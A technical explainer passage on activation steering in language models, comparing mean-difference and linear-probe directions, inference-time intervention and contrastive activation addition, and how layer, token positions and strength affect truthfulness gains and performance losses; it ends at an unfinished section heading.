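# Steering language models along mean-difference and probe directions, and why it often harms performance

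## Activations, probes and steering vectors

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations while it generates text. The model's weights and the prompt stay the same. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. It lists easy reversal among steering's advantages, since whoever runs the model can stop adding the vector. Researchers have used such vectors to make models more truthful, to change the sentiment of their text, and to make them refuse more or fewer requests.

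Most of this work gets its vector in one of two ways. The mean difference is the average activation over texts that have some property minus the average over texts that lack it. The probe weight direction is the weights of a linear classifier that tells the two groups of texts apart. Both take little compute. But a vector that detects a property very well may hardly change that property when used for steering, and steering strongly enough to change it can make the model worse at answering questions or writing readable sentences.

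### A token's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that predict the next token of a text from the tokens before it. A token is a word or part of a word, and each one has a number. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), "cat" becomes 1777. An embedding table maps this number to a vector, a list of several thousand values that the model learned in training.

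That vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so at any point the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Among models common in steering research, Llama 2 7B Chat has a stream 4,096 numbers long and 32 layers, while Qwen2.5 7B Instruct has a stream 3,584 numbers long and 28 layers (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*).

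Each layer makes two additions to the stream:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

The attention output is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which run in parallel (32 heads per layer in Llama 2 7B Chat). Each head assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of information from their streams, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In "the film was not good", a head might bring information about "not" to the position of "good". Only attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

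Before each block, the model also normalises its input by rescaling a copy of the stream to a standard size. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the classic method, which subtracts the average of the stream's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and then applies learned weights. Llama 2 skips the subtraction. With either method, the block's input depends on the stream's direction and hardly at all on its length.

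After the last layer, the model normalises its activations once more and multiplies them by an "unembedding" matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

An activation is any of these intermediate vectors: the residual stream after layer 14, say, or the output of a single head. Steering replaces an activation $h$ with

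$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. Since the layers themselves work by addition, this is the same sort of operation that the network performs anyway. Elhage and colleagues also point out that whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a vector added at layer 14 becomes part of the input to every layer above.

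### Probes and how to score them

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes an activation $h$ and predicts a label for the text. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the products, which gives a score $w \cdot h$. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the weights $w$ until high scores go with one label and low scores with the other.

In a typical case, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023, *Inference-Time Intervention*) ran 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, through LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained a probe on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many of the probes did no better than guessing, which here means 50% accuracy, and the best reached 83.3%.

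Testing on fresh examples matters because an activation contains so many numbers that a probe can fit its training labels by chance. Even a probe that scores well on fresh examples may have learned the task itself from the training data, rather than found information that the model had already worked out. Ferrando and colleagues describe one check, which is to train a second probe on randomised labels and compare it with the first.

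Accuracy also depends on where one puts the threshold between "true" and "false". The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. An AUROC of 0.95 means that the probe orders 95% of such pairs correctly, which is a weaker result than 95% accuracy. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width and the groups are equally large, it corresponds to about 88% accuracy at the best threshold. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026), the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.98.

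### Why people expected steering to work

The idea goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that older language systems assigned to single words. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the difference to the vector for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris". The difference behaves like a direction for "capital of". According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts also correspond to directions in a language model's activations, and the further an activation lies along a concept's direction, the more strongly it represents that concept. If so, adding a vector in that direction to an activation should strengthen the concept there.

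Braun separates a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong one, that all or nearly all of them are. At least the weak version is plausible, because much of a transformer is matrix multiplication, which handles directions easily, and because normalisation discards length but preserves direction. Ferrando and colleagues also cite experimental evidence, in which subtracting a multiple of a sentiment direction from the residual stream made a model write text of the opposite sentiment. However, experimenters have found small networks in which different distances along one axis represent different things, whereas the hypothesis predicts that they represent different amounts of the same thing. Braun concludes that the strong version is almost certainly false for transformers, and Ostermann and colleagues argue that steering needs only the weak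 one.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) explains that steering without side effects also requires unrelated concepts to lie at right angles to one another, so that a push along one leaves the others unchanged. This is hard to satisfy because a space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles, and many researchers suspect that models represent far more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) adds that a direction computed from a limited set of examples can pick up incidental differences between the two groups of texts.

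### Predicting a property and changing it

"This direction predicts truthfulness" and "moving along this direction makes the model more truthful" are separate claims that are easily confused. Researchers can test the first on labelled texts without intervening in the model, but to test the second they must add the vector, run the altered model and measure its output.

A line of algebra shows how little the first claim guarantees. Add a multiple of the probe's own weights to an activation, and the probe's score becomes

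$$w \cdot (h + \alpha w) = w \cdot h + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

Any positive $\alpha$ raises the score, in any model, whatever the probe has learned. But the later layers apply their own weights to the shifted activation instead of computing that score, and those weights may respond to $w$ strongly, weakly, or in some unwanted way. Ferrando and colleagues similarly argue that a probe's high accuracy shows a correlation between activations and labels but is no evidence that the model uses the information.

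Li and colleagues found that a probe on LLaMA-7B's activations told true answers from false ones 40 percentage points more accurately than the model itself answered questions. They based their method, inference-time intervention, on the idea that the activations already contained the information and that shifting them along the truthful direction might bring it out. That reading is reasonable, but the gap also fits a less hopeful one, because it shows that a probe can decode information that does not govern what the model writes.

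According to Ostermann and colleagues, Park and colleagues formalised the linear representation hypothesis in 2024 with two definitions, one connected to probing and the other to steering, and joined them through a special way of measuring angles called the causal inner product. Sadeghi and Becker note that experiments were still needed to determine whether the best probe is also the best steering vector when angles are measured in the ordinary way.

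### What "degraded performance" means

Researchers measure the damage from steering in several ways, and a model can pass one test while failing another.

Benchmark accuracy is the most familiar measure of performance. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. Losses are usually given in percentage points, so a fall from 60% to 57% is a loss of three points. Raj sets limits of one, three and five points on MMLU and two other benchmarks. He accepts a steering strength only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the change stays within the limit, so a strength can't pass just because the test set is too small to detect a loss.

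TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, chosen because people often get them wrong through a common misconception. Each comes with several true and several false answers. In the multiple-choice version, the model has to give a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. In the open version, it writes its own answer, and the usual score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness so that a model can't score well by always replying "I have no comment". In steering research, TruthfulQA scores measure the intended effect of vectors meant to make a model more truthful, and the side effects of vectors with other purposes.

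Neither benchmark is a good test of whether the model can still hold a conversation. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses another language model to grade open-ended replies from 0 to 2 for fluency and, separately, for relevance to the instruction. Separate grades are useful because a steered model can write a fluent paragraph about the wrong subject. A third grade measures how clearly the reply expresses the intended concept. The three grades are combined using a harmonic mean, which is zero if any one of them is zero.

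Next-token loss, which needs no grader, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of about 1.39, and its perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss, is 4. The same name is used for two different measurements of steered models. Li and colleagues and Raj compute the steered model's loss on ordinary human text, to see whether it still predicts language well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) scores the steered model's text with the unsteered model, to see whether the output still looks natural.

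The last measure, KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), compares the steered model with its unsteered self. For a given piece of text, let $p_0$ be the next-token probabilities without steering and $p_T$ those with it:

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_{v} p_0(v) \ln \frac{p_0(v)}{p_T(v)} .$$

KL divergence is zero if steering leaves the model's next-token predictions unchanged. If the unsteered model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the steered one splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.51. Sadeghi and Becker average it over 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences, unrelated to the steered concept, and compare steering vectors only at strengths that produce the same average. This measures how much the predictions changed, but not whether they got worse. Sadeghi and Becker also warn that two vectors with equal divergence on neutral text may disrupt a particular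 task to different degrees.

### The random-direction control

When a steering vector changes a model's behaviour, any vector of the same size might have had a similar effect. The standard check is to repeat the experiment with a random vector. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured rate of one class of story events by 6.58 percentage points compared with no steering. The probe direction had a much larger effect. Compared with the random direction, adding it raised the rate by 23.70 points and subtracting it lowered the rate by 17.78 points. The experiment used only one random direction, and another might have had a different effect.

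A fair control must also affect the model's output as strongly as the steering vector does, and matching their lengths doesn't ensure this. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, show that for small shifts the KL divergence depends on both the vector's length and how sensitive the output is to its direction. A random vector of the right length may barely change the output, so outperforming it proves little. They therefore adjust the strength of every vector until its KL divergence on neutral prompts is between 0.09 and 0.11. Raj used both kinds of control, as well as mean differences computed after randomly swapping the labels within pairs. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, the real vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points, while the average for each type of control was close to zero.

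In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so random controls have almost nothing in common with the steering vector. Controls built from shuffled labels can be very similar to it. When Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, none of 320 random directions matched the real vector's average effect, but 4 of 320 shuffled-label directions exceeded it. All four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with a cosine above 0.80 (1 would mean an identical direction). If a vector has a larger effect than random directions, then, the effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model. But the vector may still represent something related to the intended concept, such as aplain tendency to contradict the user in the case of sycophancy.

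## How a shift is applied during generation

The formula $h' = h + \alpha v$ leaves open which activation to shift, at which tokens, and how far. Inference-time intervention (ITI), introduced by Li and colleagues in 2023, was an early method that specified all three. Li and colleagues also made an early comparison of the two kinds of vector, calling the mean difference the "mass mean shift" and the probe's weights the "probe weight direction". Many later methods are simpler and add a single vector to the residual stream.

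### Inference-time intervention

ITI edits the outputs of individual attention heads. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, and each produces 128 numbers per token. The edit happens just before a matrix expands these numbers to the full width of the residual stream.

Li and colleagues start with the probes they trained on labelled TruthfulQA answers, one probe per head. They rank the heads by how well the probes classify held-out answers and steer only the top $K$. After some trials they settled on 48 heads, less than 5% of the total. Each of these heads needs a direction $\theta$ of length 1, which is either the probe's weights or the mean difference between true and false answers. Every time the model predicts a next token, ITI adds a multiple of $\theta$ to the head's output:

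$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_\ell^h \left( a_\ell^h + \alpha\, \sigma_\ell^h\, \theta_\ell^h \right)$$

Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, $a_\ell^h$ is the normal output of head $h$, and $Q_\ell^h$ is the matrix that expands it. Heads outside the top $K$ have $\theta = 0$. The equation omits the feed-forward block, which ITI doesn't change.

The factor $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along $\theta$, so $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift in standard deviations. This allows the same $\alpha$ to be used for all 48 heads, because a head whose activations vary widely along its direction gets a larger shift than one whose activations hardly vary. But $\sigma$ also depends on the direction, so the mean difference and the probe weights can produce shifts of different sizes in the same head at the same $\alpha$.

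Although the formula looks like an operation on each token, it amounts to adding a constant. Multiplying by a matrix distributes over addition, so

$$Q_\ell^h \left( a_\ell^h + \alpha\, \sigma_\ell^h\, \theta_\ell^h \right) = Q_\ell^h a_\ell^h + \alpha\, Q_\ell^h \sigma_\ell^h \theta_\ell^h .$$

The first term is what the head contributes anyway. Nothing in the second term depends on the prompt or the current token. Summing it over the heads of a layer gives one fixed vector,

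$$b_\ell = \alpha \sum_{h=1}^{H} Q_\ell^h \sigma_\ell^h \theta_\ell^h ,$$

which Li and colleagues can write into the model as a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. They released a version of Llama 2 7B with the edit built in, and it runs at almost exactly the usual cost. The same algebra exposes a limitation. A question that the model would have answered correctly gets the same push as one that it would have got wrong.

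### What ITI did to LLaMA-7B

Li and colleagues tested the directions on open-ended TruthfulQA questions, always computing them from one half of the questions and testing on the other. Two fine-tuned GPT-3 models graded the answers. A human check showed that these graders slightly overrated truthfulness and underrated informativeness. The researchers searched for the best strength separately for each direction.

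| Direction | Best $\alpha$ | Truthful × informative (%) | Next-token loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 2.16 | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 2.19 | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 2.21 | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3 | 2.41 | 0.27 |

Shifting along the mean difference gained 11.8 points, while shifting along the probe weights gained only 4.3. Shifting by 20 standard deviations in a random direction had almost no effect, so these gains did not come merely from disturbing the model.

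However, the direction with the larger gain also had larger side effects. The mean difference raised the loss by 0.25, five times as much as the probe weights did, and its KL divergence was more than four times as high. Comparing each direction at its own best strength therefore doesn't hold side effects equal. If KL divergence grows with the square of the strength and the score grows in proportion to the strength, weakening the mean difference until its divergence fell to 0.06 would leave a gain of about 5.6 points, only slightly ahead of the probe weights. Both assumptions are shaky at 20 standard deviations, and later experimenters tested the question properly by matching side effects first.

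As the steering strength $\alpha$ increases, the score first rises and then falls. The model makes fewer false statements, but it also replies "I have no comment" more often, and eventually the lost information outweighs the added truthfulness. Li and colleagues leave the choice of $\alpha$ to the user, who may care more about avoiding falsehoods or more about getting an answer.

The results also depended on which parts of the model were shifted. Shifting all 1,024 heads worked best at a low strength, $\alpha = 5$, and scored 35.4. A "point-wise" alternative was to join the outputs of all heads into one long vector, train a single probe on it, and shift only the values with the largest probe weights, as many as the selected heads contain. This made 55.3% of answers truthful, compared with 45.1% for the usual selection of whole heads. But so many answers were uninformative that the combined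 score was only 39.2, and the loss rose to 4.01, equivalent to perplexity rising from about 9 to 55. The joint probe was slightly more accurate than the best single-head probe (84.4% against 83.3%), but its largest weights were a bad guide to which values could be shifted without harming the output.

ITI had larger effects on Alpaca and Vicuna, two instruction-tuned relatives of LLaMA. The combined score rose from 32.5 to 65.1 for Alpaca and from 51.5 to 74.0 for Vicuna, but the loss also rose, from 2.56 to 2.92 and from 2.63 to 3.36. When each method could use only 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, LLaMA-7B scored higher with worked examples in its prompt (49.5) than with ITI (43.5). It scored 51.4 with both.

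Applying the shift with the directions and settings from TruthfulQA raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 35.7% to 40.2%. The model also got better at telling correct answers from plausible false ones on two sets of trivia questions, from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. Li and colleagues think the gain on MMLU probably reflects the similarity between its questions and those in TruthfulQA. The result counts against any claim that shifts always harm performance. But LLaMA-7B is an early model with a lot of room for improvement on MMLU, so the result is weaker evidence about models that already answer most of the questions correctly.

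Researchers still use ITI as a baseline. In *IDEEA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it with the mean difference on six newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They steered one to three times as many heads as a layer has, at strengths of only 2 to 6 standard deviations. In Llama 2 7B, most heads had probe accuracies near chance, and the more accurate heads clustered around the middle layers. They argue that a direction from a chance-level head is mostly noise, so steering there lowers performance without changing the behaviour.

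### Adding one vector to the residual stream

ITI needs a probe for every head to decide where to steer. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses no probes. Its method, activation addition, needs two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It pads the prompts to equal length, runs both through the model, and subtracts one set of residual-stream activations from the other at a chosen layer, which gives one vector for each token position. It then multiplies these vectors by a coefficient and adds them to the activations of the user's prompt at the matching positions before the model continues. The change affects later tokens because their attention heads draw on the altered positions.

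In one demonstration, researchers steered GPT-2 XL by adding the difference between its activations on "weddings" and on a blank prompt. When they added it at the best layer, more than 90% of the completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) reduces this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built the pairs from multiple-choice questions. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "(A)" for yes and "(B)" for no. They ran each question through the model twice, once with each letter appended, and recorded the residual stream at the letter. They then subtracted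 one recording from the other and averaged the results over all questions to get the mean difference. Since the two texts in a pair are identical up to the last letter, much of what is specific to the question cancels out.

During generation, CAA adds the vector to one layer's activations at every token position after the user's prompt. With the sycophancy vector at a strength of 2, Llama 2 7B Chat called eating only dessert "a great idea", while at −2 it advised a balanced diet.

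Like ITI, CAA adds a constant vector. CAA adds it directly to the residual stream, while ITI intervenes only through selected attention heads, across many layers. CAA is simpler, but the user must still choose the layer, the token positions and the strength.

### The layer

Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at each layer with multipliers of −1 and 1. The effect was largest around layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and usually at layer 14 or 15 of the 13B version. Raj found similar depths in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, where the best layers for seven behaviours were about 35% to 52% of the way through the model. In Qwen2.5 7B, they were 63% to 70% of the way through. According to *TopoSteer* (2026), steering a Llama 8B model along a mean difference improved performance at layer 15, changed little at early layers, and reduced performance below the unsteered level at some other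 layers.

Panickssery and colleagues offer some evidence about why steering works in the middle layers. In early layers, the activations for the two answers differ mainly by letter. They begin to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the model. The researchers also took the vector from layer 13 and added it at other layers. It worked at earlier layers, in some cases better than at layer 13, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17, perhaps because the model had already used the relevant information by then.

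The best layer also depends on the behaviour, at least in some experiments. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), which steers with a modified vector, lists layer 21 for sentiment but layer 10 for toxicity in a Qwen model. For refusal, the best layers were 20 in Qwen, 10 in Llama and 8 in Mistral.

Searching for the layer is therefore part of the cost of steering. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested 22 layers at five strengths, which took 110 runs for each behaviour and model. They then tried to predict the good layers from the activations that went into the steering vector. Their measure, the discriminability index, projects these activations onto the mean difference and compares the gap between the classes with the spread within them:

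$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}_+ - \text{mean}_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{var}_+ + \text{var}_-)}}$$

On multiple-choice questions, steering only at the layer with the highest $d'$ achieved a median of 83% of the improvement from the full search. Trying the top three layers achieved 97% and took 15 runs instead of 110.

How well a direction separates the two classes is useful for choosing among layers, but it doesn't guarantee that steering there will help. For sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, steering at the layers with the highest $d'$ lowered the share of answers showing the intended behaviour from 86% to 82%, while steering at the layer from the full search raised it to 88%. With only 50 test questions per behaviour, these differences amount to one or two answers.

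### The token positions

Activation addition shifts a few positions in the prompt, and CAA shifts every position after the prompt. Other methods shift the whole prompt, only its last token, or both the prompt and the reply. The effect of a given strength depends on which positions the method shifts.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* compares the effects of steering different sets of tokens in Llama 2 7B Chat. The experimenters raised the strength of a mean-difference vector until most outputs became corrupted, meaning nonsense or heavy repetition. The limit was 80 when they steered only the last prompt token or only the generated tokens, 5 when they steered all prompt tokens, and 3 when they steered all prompt and generated tokens. In Gemma 2B, the first two limits were 50, and the other two were again 5 and 3.

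This is likely because shifting the whole prompt changes all the representations of the question that the model attends to as it writes, while output-only steering leaves them unchanged. The replies in this test were at most 32 tokens long. In a longer reply, later tokens attend to a growing number of steered tokens, so the limit for output-only steering may well be lower.

Panickssery and colleagues suspected that shifting every token after the prompt limits how strong the shift can be before the text gets worse. They suggested shifting fewer tokens to get a larger effect for the same loss of text quality.

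### The strength and its units

A steering strength of 2 can't be interpreted on its own, because it multiplies a vector whose length depends on the behaviour, the layer and the model. The activations it is added to also vary in length. Their norms grow with depth, and *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) notes that they grow with model size too. A shift of the same length can therefore be negligible in one layer or model and overwhelming in another.

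Many researchers therefore scale the vector to the activation. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \hat{v},$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the steering vector shrunk or stretched to length 1. The strength is now a fraction of the activation's own length. Since normalisation largely discards length, it helps to think of the result as a rotation. A push at right angles to the activation turns it by about 6 degrees at $\alpha = 0.1$, 27 degrees at 0.5 and 45 degrees at 1.

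Scaling the shift by the length of each token's activation makes it vary from token to token, so it can't be built into the model as a bias. *From Stories to Features* (2026) keeps the shift constant by using the average activation length at the layer instead, with strengths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. Unusually short activations then change direction more than the others.

The lengths of the steering vectors also affect which layer appears to work best. Panickssery and colleagues scaled the vectors for different behaviours to the same length within each layer, but did not equalise lengths across layers. They acknowledge that this choice may partly explain which layers they preferred, since another layer might have done better with a different multiplier.

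How far to push is partly a matter of theory. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed the mean difference in a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. For each token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after texts with the target property minus the average after texts without it. For small $\alpha$, the increase in next-token loss is

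$$\Delta \text{loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \alpha^2 \cdot \text{average variance of } M(z),$$

where the variance is over the tokens that might come next, and the average is over contexts. There is no term proportional to $\alpha$ itself, because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible loss and a step in either direction can only raise it. Doubling a small push should thus quadruple the damage. When the push is very large, the original activation becomes a negligible part of the sum. The model then predicts the same next tokens whatever the prompt was, and the loss levels off.

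Eleven real models followed this pattern on a million tokens of web text. At a strength of 200, pushing towards "joy" put "happiness" and "laughter" among the most likely next tokens. The prediction that any push raises the loss concerns average loss over all kinds of text, so it is consistent with ITI's gain on MMLU. A model can get better at one kind of question while getting worse at predicting text in general, as LLaMA-7B did.

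Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing the strength in two steps. The user first finds the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searches lower strengths for the one that produces the most of the desired property at an acceptable loss.

For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of steering, Raj fixed the layer, tried four nonzero strengths, and chose the most effective one that kept benchmark losses within a set limit. He then tested that strength on fresh questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 32 combinations had no usable strength. Of the other 24, only nine both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on the fresh questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did. Raj warns that the one-point limit may reject some harmless settings, because with about 1,500 questions per benchmark it is hard to rule out a loss of that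 size. He also chose each layer only for its effect on behaviour, so a layer with a slightly weaker effect might have reduced benchmark scores less.

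## What the mean difference and the probe weights each measure

Li and colleagues computed both of their steering vectors from the same labelled answers, but the vectors had quite different effects on LLaMA-7B. The mean difference is the change in the average activation from one class of texts to the other. The probe weights are used to score a single activation, and are chosen so that the scores of the two classes overlap as little as possible. Weights that separate the classes well may still use parts of the activation unrelated to the property, in which case steering along them changes those parts too.

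### The two formulas

Let $\mu_1$ be the average activation of the texts that have a property, and $\mu_0$ the average of those that lack it. The mean difference is

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0 .$$

As Braun points out, CAA's average difference over paired prompts equals the difference between the two class means, so re-pairing the same texts at random wouldn't change it. Pairing still helps because it puts the same questions in both classes.

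A probe's weights also depend on how activations vary around those averages. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ describes this variation in a square table with one row and one column for each number in the activation. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number among texts with the same label, and the other entries show how strongly two numbers rise and fall together. The Fisher discriminant, a classifier from 1936, combines this table with the mean difference:

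$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1} \Delta\mu .$$

Multiplying the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix shrinks it along directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot and stretches it along directions in which they vary little.

Among all directions of length 1, the mean difference produces the widest gap between the two classes' average scores. The discriminant produces the widest gap relative to the spread of scores within each class. This ratio is essentially the $d'$ that Hundia and colleagues used to choose layers. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other way of scoring activations has a higher AUROC than the discriminant.

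Most researchers train their probes by logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the predicted probabilities fit the labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that this method finds the discriminant's direction when the classes are bell-shaped with equal covariance and the data is unlimited. Real datasets are often too small for this result to hold. Sadeghi and Becker note that if there are fewer examples than dimensions and the classes are perfectly separable, a probe with almost no penalty on its weights tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The discriminant is therefore an approximation that won't exactly match every trained probe.

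### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The class averages differ by 2 in the first number and not at all in the second. Within each class, both numbers have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8:

$$\Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To make this concrete, imagine that the first number depends on both the sentiment and the length of a text, and the second only on its length. A high first number could then come from a positive text or merely from a long one. The second number helps to tell these apart, so a good classifier subtracts some of it:

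$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Scoring texts along the mean difference is the same as scoring them by the first number alone. The class averages are then 2 apart and the standard deviation is 1, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. With the discriminant's weights, the averages are still 2 apart, but the variance falls to $1 + 0.64 - 2(0.8)(0.8) = 0.36$ and the standard deviation to 0.6. The AUROC rises to 0.99, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs drops from 8% to 1%.

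A steering step of length 1 along the mean difference raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. A step of the same length along the discriminant raises the first number by only 0.78 and lowers the second by 0.62, even though the classes don't differ in the second number. In the sentiment and length example, the step along the discriminant makes the activation more like that of a positive text, but also more like that of a short one.

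The step along the discriminant also goes further from the usual activations. To see this, we can measure a step $u$ in standard deviations of the activation cloud, taking the correlation into account:

$$\text{distance} = \sqrt{u^\top \Sigma_W^{-1} u} .$$

This is the step's ordinary length after "whitening", a change of coordinates that makes the numbers uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. A unit step along the mean difference covers 1.7 standard deviations, more than 1 because the two numbers usually rise together and the step raises only one of them. A unit step along the discriminant covers 2.2 because it moves them in opposite directions. If we lengthen both steps until the first number rises by 2, the gap between the classes, the distances become 3.3 along the mean difference and 5.7 along the discriminant.

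### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers ran into this problem before anyone steered language models. They often train classifiers on readings from electrodes or brain scans, but the channels with the largest weights are not necessarily where the activity of interest happens. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who assumed otherwise might cut in the wrong place.

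Their simplest example has two channels. The first records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1), which puts half of the weight on a channel with no brain signal. In their second example, the useful channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the other channel has a correlation of 0.04. The best classifier gives the nearly useless channel twice the weight of the useful one, and the classifier's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the label.

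Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish a filter from an activation pattern. A filter is a set of weights for extracting a signal from the data. A pattern describes how strongly, and with which sign, the signal shows up in each channel. A filter has to pick up the signal and cancel the noise at once, and its weights alone don't reveal which of them do which job. To convert a filter $w$ into a pattern $a$, one multiplies it by the covariance of the data:

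$$a \propto \Sigma_h w .$$

Each entry of $a$ is the covariance between one channel and the classifier's score. Brain researchers still use this conversion, for instance in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

Applied to the discriminant, the conversion gives back the mean difference. Here $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations with both classes together, so it includes the variation within the classes and the gap between them:

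$$\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top ,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of texts with the property. Now multiply both terms by $w$. The first becomes $\Sigma_W w$, which is $\Delta\mu$ by the definition of the discriminant. The second contains $\Delta\mu^\top w$, a single number $g$ that measures the gap between the two classes' average scores. Together they give

$$\Sigma_h w = \Delta\mu + \pi(1-\pi)\,g\,\Delta\mu ,$$

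and both parts point along $\Delta\mu$. In the worked example, $\Sigma_W$ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), and the second number has dropped out. The discriminant is the filter and the mean difference is its pattern. The two would point the same way if all the numbers in an activation were uncorrelated and equally variable, but real activations are nothing like that.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how far apart the mean-difference and probe directions are. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B reason step by step on 25 tasks and recorded the activation at each token of the reasoning. They then inserted each activation into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the activation by whether the model now answered correctly. For each task, they trained logistic probes to predict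 this label at three layers, for a total of 150 probes across the two models.

The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen (angles of about 73 and 77 degrees). The pattern and the mean difference pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99. This is close to what the algebra predicts, so it mainly confirms that the discriminant is a good model of these probes.

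The weights also depended more on the training questions than the pattern or the mean difference did. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two most dissimilar versions. The median cosine for the weights was 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for both the pattern and the mean difference.

The mean difference describes how activations differ between classes. Neither it nor the probe weights measure how later layers respond when those activations are shifted, so the mean difference is not necessarily the better steering vector.

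### When another feature overlaps

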